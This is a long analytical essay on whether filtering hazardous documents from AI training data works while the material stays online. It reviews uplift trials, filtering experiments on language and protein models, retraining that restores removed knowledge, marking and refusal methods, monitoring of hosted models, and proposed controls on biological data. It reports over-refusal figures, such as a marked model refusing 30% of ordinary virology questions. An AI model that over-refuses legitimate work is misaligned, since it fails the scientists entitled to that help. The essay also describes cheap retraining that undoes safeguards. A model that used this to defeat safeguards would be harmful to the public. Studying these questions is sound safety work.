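A trial can also make a model look less useful than it is if the control group gets help from AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, points out that search engines now include AI answers, so people in a control group may use a model without meaning to. They may also use one at home or talk to someone in the other group. Active Site blocked AI tools on its own devices, and only four people in its internet group later admitted to occasional use. Leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

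Effort is harder to control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may greatly affect performance. Most of those who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for right answers, so they had little reason to cheat or to spend another hour searching the web. Someone planning an attack might try much harder. A model would probably matter less to someone willing to search for weeks, but that person might also learn to use the model better.

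METR suggests that trials may understate what models can do because participants may be slow to learn how to use them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of people with models never showed one a photograph of their work. But people who used models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better at growing cells, so more practice might not have helped. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, which made some things easier than they would be for an attacker.

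Trials are also slow. The one at Active Site took four people over a year and cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new leading models while it was running. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the cheaper tests that companies can repeat for every model. If a trial revealed a danger, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. But a developer has to decide whether to filter the training data before the model exists, so a trial of the finished model can only inform that decision for the next one.

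### The missing comparison

No published trial has given some people a filtered model and others the same model without the filter. Beam's developer compared its model with a different model, not an unfiltered version of its own. Researchers have therefore inferred the effect of filtering by combining trials of people using ordinary models with tests of what filtered models can do on their own.

A filter can't normally take away more help than the unfiltered model gives, so the existing trials suggest an upper limit on a filter's effect. In the Active Site trial, a filter could have lowered the success rate by at most about 11 percentage points, and perhaps not at all. But that limit applies to beginners using mid-2025 models, and the written trials are consistent with much larger effects.

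Measuring the filtering effect directly would take two models that differ only in their training data, both with web search. The difficulty is that it may be much smaller than the uplift, and small differences require very large groups. In the earlier example of the glazes, 20% of beginners succeeded with the web alone, 27% with a filtered model and 30% with an unfiltered one. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each group needs roughly this many people:

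n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

- Uplift, 20% against 30%: about 290 people in each group
- Filtering effect, 27% against 30%: about 3,550 people in each group

According to METR, adding another model to a trial is easy once the trial has participants, but recruiting 7,100 beginners for two groups would not be easy. A trial might need fewer participants if it recorded how long people took or how far they got, as well as whether they finished.

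## What filtering achieves while the documents stay online

Nobody has recruited 7,100 beginners for such a trial. It is much cheaper to train two models, one with the hazardous documents and one without, and give both the same test. This measures how filtering affects a model's knowledge, but not what a person can do with the model's help. It is still relevant to the version of the already-public argument in which filtering is futile because reasoning, retraining or search restores what the filter removed.

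### A third less, or three points less

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained pairs of models from scratch. They trained one model in each pair on ordinary data and the other on data without the documents a classifier had flagged as useful for weapons. They built the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models were trained on the same number of documents. They then tested the models on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge close to weapons work.

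At the filter setting the team chose, a medium-sized model's accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. That is a drop of 2.9 percentage points, but the team describes it as a 33% reduction. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing still scores about 25% by guessing, and only the part above 25% reflects knowledge:

- Without the filter: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- With the filter: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
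- Relative reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

Subtracting the lucky guesses is fair, but the percentage doesn't show how little the model knew without the filter. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, a score of 33.7% means it knows about 12 answers in 100, and 30.8% means it knows about 8. The filter therefore removed only about four answers in 100, which provides little evidence about what it would do to a model that knows most of the answers.

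The filtered model did not score significantly lower on exam questions in chemistry and biology, or on general knowledge, prose and code. The maths scores varied too much to interpret. A stricter filter reduced performance mainly in chemistry and biology.

A developer apparently has to train a model to find out whether a filter works, because a classifier's accuracy on labelled examples can mislead. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the most accurate classifier on such examples was a large model that followed written instructions. It cost too much to run on everything, so the team tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. The team suspects that its labelled examples, which a language model had written, did not resemble real web pages.

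### Retraining a filtered model

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports a much larger effect. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more scientific and instructional text. One version of their filter used only the list of technical terms. For the last 50 billion tokens, the other version added a classifier that restored harmless documents the list had flagged. This cut the share of documents removed from that portion from 9.36% to 4.96%. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

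O'Brien and colleagues also used a stricter test. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP, so a model can do well without knowing any biology. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

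The filter was also much less precise than those scores might suggest. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* biology classifier had a precision of 44% at a setting that catches 98% of the target documents, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, over about 10,000 training steps, which took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still did much worse on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some fail even when no one is trying to remove them. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text undid the ones in this study but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

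This is good evidence against the claim that retraining makes filtering pointless, but 17 hours on two chips is not much of an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They have more hope that the text will be hard to get. Their retraining set had about 24,000 documents and came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who wanted to retrain a model for harmful purposes would have to find a large collection of similar documents, which would take more than one lucky search, and recognise which were correct.

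Researchers disagree about how much text is needed to restore the knowledge that filtering removes. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. Their largest filtered model matched the unfiltered model of the same size after retraining on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

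That is about 3,000 times less text than the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood, but the two experiments measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict the wording of medical papers as well as the unfiltered one. Some of that skill is probably style, which a model can pick up quickly, and a small unfiltered model doesn't know much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* tested for particular facts, which are more relevant to misuse, but its retraining set may have lacked some of the facts in the test. A developer can't tell from either number how much retraining a filtered version of a current model would withstand.

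Removing more subjects may not help much either. Shilov and colleagues trained some small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles, and others without its medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles as well. The models trained without only biology needed 85 million tokens of retraining to recover their knowledge of it, while those trained without all four subjects needed 92 million, or 8% more.

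### Removing words instead of documents

An article about a hydroponic farm might mention in passing that clean growing conditions reduce food poisoning. A filter for medical text has to keep or discard the whole article unless it can remove only those words. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford built such a filter for *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. The filter blanks out medical tokens and stops the model from learning to predict them. Like Glarou and Jaggi, they used medicine as the substitute and biology as the neighbouring subject they wanted to keep.

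The researchers trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, the token-filtered model was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The document-filtered model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and the token-filtered model answered health questions correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote, for example, that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

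The trend with size is encouraging because the usual worry is that filtering will work less well on larger models. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so they may learn more from the few documents a filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it as an open question whether larger models will need ever wider filters. Rathi and Radford warn that their trend could reverse in much larger models, and they found that even a small rate of labelling errors made filtering considerably less effective. Shilov and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to keep a small model from learning Spanish, using training data made up of children's stories in English and Spanish. Leaving in a small share of the Spanish stories undid much of the filter's effect.

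Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced the model's ability in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects. Glarou and Jaggi report figures for a similar comparison. They also tested their own method, suppression, which filters out documents and then occasionally trains the model to do *worse* on some of them. The table gives results for their largest models. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct exam answers.

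| What the developers did | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Retraining needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtered tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Filtered documents and added suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 million tokens |

Either kind of filter did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine. Suppression did more damage to medicine for the same damage to biology. Retraining after suppression took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as after filtering documents alone, but still only the length of about 20 novels.

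In all of these experiments, losing the target subject counts as a success, though a doctor would not see the loss of medicine that way. If a developer filters virology instead, virologists lose the most, and their loss doesn't appear in the scores for biology or general knowledge. The scores also come from exam questions and text prediction, and none of these studies surveyed working scientists about whether a filtered model had become less useful to them. The measured losses are therefore probably too low.

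### Working out what is missing

A model might not need the documents if it can work out what they contained by reasoning. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) tested this with harmless knowledge. It used unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, to make three models forget 20 classic algorithms, then gave them problems that called for those algorithms. For 9 of the 20, no model reinvented the algorithm without help. The models did better with hints, and more detailed hints helped more.

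Stronger models would presumably reinvent more of the algorithms, but algorithms are a favourable case because a model can derive them from logic alone. A model can't use logic alone to work out which of three forum posts about a camera shutter is right, since that depends on what happened when people tried the suggestions. The hints may matter more in practice. A user who has found half of a method can give it to a capable model and ask for the rest, which could make up for a missing document.

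### When the model can search

The argument that filtering is futile is most convincing when the model has a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, meant to be hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, because filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to read.

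The team could impair that ability with circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. Filtering and circuit breaking worked well together because each covered a weakness of the other. But every combination failed when someone both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

The model in this test was given the right abstract, but on the real web someone has to find it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) included that step in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, though they studied unlearning instead of filtering. They made a small open model forget facts about public figures, then tested it with and without tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply.

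| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.7 | 74.6 |
| After unlearning | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| Difference | 13.1 | 6.0 |

When both models could search, the original scored 6 points higher on knowledge of these people than the model that had "forgotten" them, roughly half its lead without tools. For one other unlearning method the lead also roughly halved once both models had tools, and for the remaining two it grew slightly. With all four methods, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original without them, but this is weaker evidence that filtering is futile, because only one of the models could search. Famous people are also among the easiest subjects to look up. If search doesn't close the gap for them, it may leave a larger one for information that is scattered or badly indexed.

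A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the owner of the old folding camera asks a model a question about its shutter. Let *k* be the chance that an unfiltered model already knows the answer, *f* the chance that a search turns up the right document, and *u* the chance that a model reads the document correctly. A filtered model that knows nothing about shutters succeeds with probability *fu*. An unfiltered model can fall back on the same search when it doesn't know, so it succeeds with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)*fu*. The difference between them is:

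k + (1 − k)fu − fu = k(1 − fu)

With *k* = 60% and *u* = 90%, this gives:

| Chance that a search finds the document | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 96% | 6 points |
| 50% | 45% | 78% | 33 points |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 60 points |

Filtering has most of its effect on documents below the top row. The already-public argument treats every hazardous document as if it belonged in the top row, and the test with the abstracts was deliberately set there. Researchers can measure which row a document belongs in by having people or search tools look for it.

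The calculation probably overstates how well the filtered model would do, because an unfiltered model can search for the faulty part by its name, *Hemmwerk*, while a filtered one may have only "shutter stuck open" to search with. But a patient user can keep rephrasing the search, which moves the document up the table. Answering one question also falls far short of completing a project.

O'Brien and colleagues offer another reply in a footnote. If a model can find a document with a search tool, a person can use the same tool without the model, so the model adds little. This is the already-public argument applied to filtered models, and it overlooks that a filtered model can still translate and explain the document. But if the reply is right, and a filtered model with search adds almost nothing to the internet, then filtering has removed almost all the help that the unfiltered model gave. People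 who say that search makes filtering futile therefore have to believe that the filtered model is still very useful for reasons other than the facts it has lost.

### Keeping the knowledge and refusing to share it

Lee, Han and Yun argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) that removing knowledge is a mistake. They think that a model refuses more precisely when it retains the knowledge it is withholding, and that data filtering "permanently destroys content that may serve legitimate purposes".

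One method puts a special marker in front of hazardous sentences during extra training. The model learns to give the hazardous answer after the marker and to refuse the same question without it. The company that runs the model never inserts the marker, so users get the refusal, even if they type the marker themselves.

The table gives results for a 14-billion-parameter model. The last column combines biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

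| Treatment | Hazardous biology questions | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Marking | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| A leading unlearning method | 22.9% | 72.7% |

Scores can fall below 25% because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. This model knew far more hazardous material than the one in the Anthropic experiment, so the drop is more impressive. Marking also did better than unlearning when the models had to write out their answers. The unlearned model rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but judges found usable hazardous details in 13.8% of its replies, compared with 6.9% with marking.

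Lee and colleagues also tested whether hazardous knowledge makes refusals more precise. They varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the training data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing dangerous questions without refusing harmless ones, though the correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 training runs).

This is a serious alternative, but the study compares marking only with unlearning and refusal training, not with a filtered model. The knowledge is also less available to legitimate users than the title suggests. When asked for written answers, the marked model refused 30% of ordinary virology questions, which is better than the 48% for refusal training alone but would still frustrate a virologist.

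Rathi and Radford's results complicate the theory. They trained filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. So a model can learn to decline a whole subject it knows almost nothing about, perhaps because unfamiliar words are easy to recognise. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones, and the filtered models were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine. Lee and colleagues may well be right about the harder task of refusing part of a subject and answering the rest.

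### Would a filtered model write unsafe code?

An older version of this dispute concerned computer security. A 2023 forum post, *On excluding dangerous information from training*, proposed removing material about hacking from training data because the subject is narrow and most people never need it. A commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code and at best warn users about it, and that users in a hurry would ignore the warning. The commenter expected the same problem with biology and laboratory safety guidelines.

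The post's author answered that writing safe code and breaking into systems require quite different knowledge. Programmers need to know common mistakes and how to avoid them, so that material should stay, but they don't need a catalogue of past break-ins or details of protections that the operating system applies automatically. The author added that examples of unsafe code might teach a model to write more of it.

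*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Manar H., 2025) now provides a little evidence for that last point. Xia and Manar H. trained one model on a collection of Python code and another on the same collection after a scanning program had removed functions with detectable security flaws. They concluded that secure training data matters for the reliability of AI programming tools. But they removed flawed code, not explanations of how attackers exploit it, so the commenter's original worry remains untested. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists hacking and defensive security as a case where the harmful and useful skills may be too closely linked to separate by filtering.

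Other parts of the 2023 post are out of date. The author thought a filter could miss a fair amount and still work, because models at the time needed many examples to learn anything. The author also expected it to be a long time before models could look up the missing material themselves.

### Open-weight and hosted models

The case for filtering depends heavily on who controls the model. A company that hosts its own model can refuse requests, monitor conversations and block search results. Marking works only in this setting, and Lee and colleagues say it offers no protection once an attacker has the weights. Any protection for an open-weight model has to be built into the model itself, because users can connect it to any search tool and run it unobserved, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

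For a hosted model, the filter is arguably redundant. It can't stop the model from reading hazardous documents it finds through search, so the company needs a monitor anyway. A monitor good enough to catch a filtered model looking something up should also catch an unfiltered model answering from memory. Rathi and Radford have a partial answer. A model without the knowledge has to reason at length to reach it, which gives the monitor more text to examine than a short answer from memory would.

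Filtering a hosted model's training data also withholds the same knowledge from every user. Anthropic now calls filtering "a blunt instrument" that produces a single model with one fixed set of capabilities, and has explored confining dual-use knowledge to a part of the model that a developer can remove. Shilov and colleagues tested an early form of this method on Wikipedia's biology articles. For the same loss of biology knowledge, it preserved more general knowledge than filtering did, and it was less affected by mislabelled documents, but it slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. More simply, a company could give approved users a filtered model with access to a database of the missing documents, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, or train a second version on the removed text and offer it only to people the company trusts, as Rathi and Radford suggest.

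None of this is possible once the weights are public, which is why filtering makes most sense for open-weight language models. (Models trained on protein or genome sequences raise different problems.) How much filtering achieves there depends on the user. Someone who uses a filtered model offline gets very little of the removed information from it, while someone who connects it to the web gets whatever the search can find. A user with a good collection of documents and the skill to retrain the model may restore most of the missing knowledge.

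OpenAI's gpt-oss is the closest thing to a real test of filtering while the documents stay online. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered the training data with the weapons filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology, with web browsing (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The retrained model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and at most slightly better than existing open-weight models. These results helped persuade OpenAI to release gpt-oss.

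Much stronger models have since replaced o3, so the comparison is now less reassuring. The comparison also can't show how much of the result came from the filter and how much from gpt-oss being a weaker model in general. To separate the two, OpenAI would have had to train gpt-oss a second time with the documents left in.

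## Public virus sequences and biological AI models

Researchers have compared filtered and unfiltered versions of models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string of four possible letters. Evo 2, a genome model, learns to predict the next letter of DNA much as a chatbot's model learns to predict the next word, according to *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet*. Protein models such as ESM-2 learn to fill in letters hidden during training.

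A model that does this well has learned something about which sequences work in nature. Mutations it rates as very improbable often damage the protein, so biologists can estimate a mutation's effect before doing experiments. For example, Evo 2 can help sort harmful variants of a breast-cancer gene from harmless ones.

These models are a good test of the already-public argument because the data excluded from their training are easy to get. US rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover physical possession (Judd, 2026), and many of these pathogens' genetic sequences are in open databases such as GenBank. The main international network of these databases has almost no governance and allows anonymous downloads, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. Anyone with some training in biology who looks for the excluded data is therefore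 almost certain to find them.

But nobody can tell what a mutation would do just by reading a virus's genome. Predicting that takes software that has compared a great many sequences. The first step of the argument, that anyone can obtain the information without the model, therefore applies to the sequences but not to what the model learns from them. A defender could fairly reply that biologists already have other software for this, so the model should be compared with that software.

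### What two developers left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in 2025 with its weights, code and training data. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals and plants) but kept viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading an ability to "manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

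Evo 2 was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might overcome these weaknesses. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it's unclear how well the model would have done without the filtering.

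The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters, removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, covering viral proteins and proteins from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. For comparison, they trained a second model on the unfiltered data with the same amount of computing power. In the first two rows of the table, a score of 1 means that the model ranked mutations in exactly the order that experiments did, and 0 means that its ranking was useless. The last row uses a different scale, on which 1 is a perfect prediction.

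| Task | Unfiltered twin | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Ranking mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the shapes of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A score of 0.17 is about what a biologist would get from a simple table of how often one amino acid replaces another, so the filter removed nearly everything the model had learned about how these proteins evolve. It did much less damage to the model's ability to predict protein shapes, perhaps because viral proteins fold by the same physics as other proteins.

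The same model trained without the filter wasn't very good with viruses either. An older statistical method ranked mutations in viral proteins better, so on that task the filter removed an ability people could already get in a better form elsewhere. For the models of the time, this supports the argument that filtering achieves little when the information is already public, though a stronger model might outperform the older method.

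### Adding the sequences back

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, tested the warning about further training. They trained Evo 2 on public sequences from viruses that infect humans, and a control version on sequences from viruses that infect bacteria. They withheld their code and some of their methods because of the subject.

The retrained model was better than the original at predicting sequences from human viruses it hadn't seen. It also did slightly better than the control version, but not by a statistically significant margin. In a second test, the models had to identify mutations with a particular worrying effect in another virus new to them. Given one mutation with the effect and one without, the retrained model ranked them correctly about 59% of the time. The original and the control version did no better than chance, and a specialised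 tool was correct about 80% of the time.

The recovery was partial, and the specialised tool still performed far better. Black and colleagues point out that the retrained model might be useful for many tasks they did not test, whereas the specialised tool does only one. They tested only the model's predictions, not whether it could design anything. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, which describes work by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, reports that harmful knowledge may also persist inside a filtered model, where common techniques can recover it.

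### Five sizes of model

Neither Evo 2 study could measure how much of the lost ability came back, because there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare against. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by training their own models from scratch in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They used the ESM-2 design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and gave every model the same amount of training.

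The researchers used a series of filters, each removing a subset of what the next wider one removed. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the entries in the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%. The researchers then tested how well each model filled in hidden letters in protein sequences, ranked mutations, and predicted which distant parts of a protein touch each other.

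Filtering made the models worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models tended to grow with model size. For other proteins, filtering made almost no difference to the first two tasks, and the largest filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered ones on the third. The table shows how much better the largest model was than the smallest at ranking mutations.

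| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| No viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

Increasing model size helped the filtered models only 36% as much as usual on viral proteins (0.071/0.196), but almost as much as usual on other proteins. Rathi and Radford found the same trend with medical text. Maiwald and colleagues, however, found that a single family of viruses accounted for most of the loss in the ability to rank mutations, and they could be confident of a loss only for that family. Some other families showed almost no loss.

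In the second-largest models, the wider filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrow one but damaged viral predictions only about 1.6 times as much. A developer who wants to keep as much data as possible could therefore get most of the benefit from the narrow filter, although the wider filter's advantage grew with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing sequences, and the models recovered almost completely. For the largest model, the computing needed to catch up cost $47 to $79 for filling in hidden letters and roughly $16 to $23 for ranking mutations. The additional training used less than half a percent as much data as the original training.

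The cost rose with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. But it would have to rise a great deal to deter anyone with a research budget. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single design that is relatively weak on viruses, and measured the models' predictions rather than their ability to cause harm. They also left out the cost of finding the sequences, which is reasonable because most of the relevant ones are public.

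This is the strongest evidence for the futility argument. The filter worked as intended, but a user with public data could undo it for less than the price of a textbook. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes more moderately that filtering an open-weight model slows or deters people instead of blocking them. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or someone may need to control access to the data.

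### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controlling the data. The idea grew out of a meeting marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary meeting endorsed data controls to keep AI from helping with biological weapons. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) presented the proposal in *Science* in February, in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*.

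The proposal sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | Data | Main requirement for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of who downloads what |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viral sequences to certain traits, for families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
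| BDL-3 | Similar data on families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than those found in nature | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets them run their programs on the data without removing it. Staff check the results before releasing them. English researchers already use such a system for health records.

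The higher levels mostly cover functional data, which are experimental measurements linking a sequence to a virus's behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these data matter more than sequences by themselves, because cells are too complicated for anyone to predict how a virus behaves from its genome alone. They acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if this became common.

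An independent board of experts would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their data before collecting them, get a decision by a guaranteed deadline, and be able to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules because older policies left scientists to judge whether a danger was "reasonably anticipated", a vague standard. Their own definitions of the levels use the same phrase, so the board would have to clarify it.

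### Old data and new data

The governance rules would apply only to "newly created (rather than preexisting)" data. This would exempt the sequences already in GenBank, in line with the already-public argument. Copies of those sequences are on computers all over the world, so restricting the original would mainly inconvenience honest users.

The same argument does not justify publishing the next dataset, because somebody can still decide whether to release it. If every laboratory reasons that one more dataset makes no difference because so much is already available, the amount available keeps growing, and each release makes the next easier to justify. The argument is a much better reason not to recall data that is already public.

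The effect of the new rules would depend on what the new data add. The rules would not stop anyone from repeating the experiments of Black or Maiwald, which used sequences that are already public. Another sequence from a well-studied virus would probably add little. New data on a poorly studied viral family could make more difference, because Maiwald and colleagues found that models mostly needed data from a family to do well on it. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers can release open models with less worry if access to the data needed to retrain them is controlled. This would apply only to abilities that existing public data cannot restore.

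### Objections from open science

The strongest objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, considers how such controls would have affected work in early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and vaccine companies were using structural and functional data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that data might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

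Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The blogger, who otherwise admires the proposal, replies that in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be. A panel of experts would have had to decide without that evidence, and it might not have met yet. An automatic exception, triggered for example when health officials reported a new human virus, would avoid the delay but would also open up the data when they might be most dangerous.

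A broader objection is that restrictions slow research. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) considered restricting large amounts of biological data impractical and more likely to hinder research. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that most data should stay open, and Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the proposal, says that legitimate scientists should keep access to the restricted data. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Pannu objects only to posting that data "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it".

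Researchers who are eligible for restricted data may still wait months to get it. Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines and appeals because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data. Researchers who withhold data may also lose the export-control exemption for openly shared research, as the bird flu teams did.

Scientists also have career reasons to publish everything. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an earlier post on the same blog, doubts that universities will reward researchers for releasing AI tools under managed access, because promotion committees took years to recognise open-source software. Researchers who release restricted datasets would probably face the same problem.

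Nobody has settled how much data the controls must cover. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, favours tiered access to the very large datasets that laboratories will produce in the coming years, but says it is an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues recognise that the rules would also need to be international, because a dataset restricted in one country is still available everywhere if another country publishes it.

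### What carries over to text

Protein models and language models are both cheap to retrain once someone has the right data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50. But sequence databases hold labeled data in one place and in a standard format, whereas someone retraining a language model must first collect and check scattered documents. The low cost of restoring a protein model is therefore weak evidence of the total cost of restoring a language model.

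Text is also harder to filter than sequence data. A developer can look up which species a sequence comes from, but a document about a dangerous virus may be a vaccine study, a history or a news story. Narrow filters on protein data may have worked well partly because the sequences are unusually well labeled.

In another respect, the already-public argument is stronger for text, because an expert can use the information in a paper without an AI model but can't do the same with a raw genome. Protein models and chatbots also have different users. Novices can't interpret the list of scores that a protein model produces, but a chatbot can explain its answer to them, so these experiments provide almost no evidence about how much filtering would hinder novices.

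The distinction between old and new information also applies to text, for instance when a laboratory decides whether to publish details of how it solved a hazardous technical problem. But a general system of levels would be much harder to run for text. A laboratory knows before an experiment which virus it will study and what it will measure, so a board can classify the data in advance. No board could do that for every paper, blog and forum post, and requiring people to submit them for approval would restrict publishing far more broadly than the order against *The Progressive* did.

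## Measuring how easily information can be found

A single database query can show whether a virus sequence is already public, but there is no such catalogue for text. To measure how easily people can find information scattered across patents, manuals and forum posts, someone has to search for it, and the result depends on who searches, what tools they use and how long they spend.

### A probability with five inputs

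Written out with everything it depends on, findability is:

F(i, s, k, t, d) = the probability that a searcher of type *s*, using tools *k* on date *d*, has found item *i* and recognised it as correct within time *t*

How easily someone can find a piece of public information depends on who they are, what they already know, how long they search, and when. For example, a repairer who reads German might take two minutes to find the name of the part that makes an old folding camera's shutter stick, while most owners would still be searching after an hour. If someone posted an English translation of the patent a month later, the owners' chances would improve and the repairer's would hardly change.

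The item being measured is the information, which may appear in several documents. An owner who has almost no chance of finding the scanned repair manual may find the same instruction in a forum post within minutes. An audit that tested whether people could find the manual would make the instruction seem much harder to find than it is.

Sinha, Mall and Roy (2023), in *Findability*, define a narrower measure for search systems. They take the queries that a document answers well and check where the document ranks in the results for each. First place counts as 1, second as 1/2, tenth as 1/10, and anything below 100th as 0. The document's score is the average over its *n* queries:

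f = (1/n) × Σ (1/rank)

A patent that ranks 1st for one query, 4th for another and 300th for a third scores (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.42. The score drops steeply with rank because people rarely look far down the list. Sinha and colleagues cite an analysis of Google results in which only 0.63% of users clicked on anything below tenth place.

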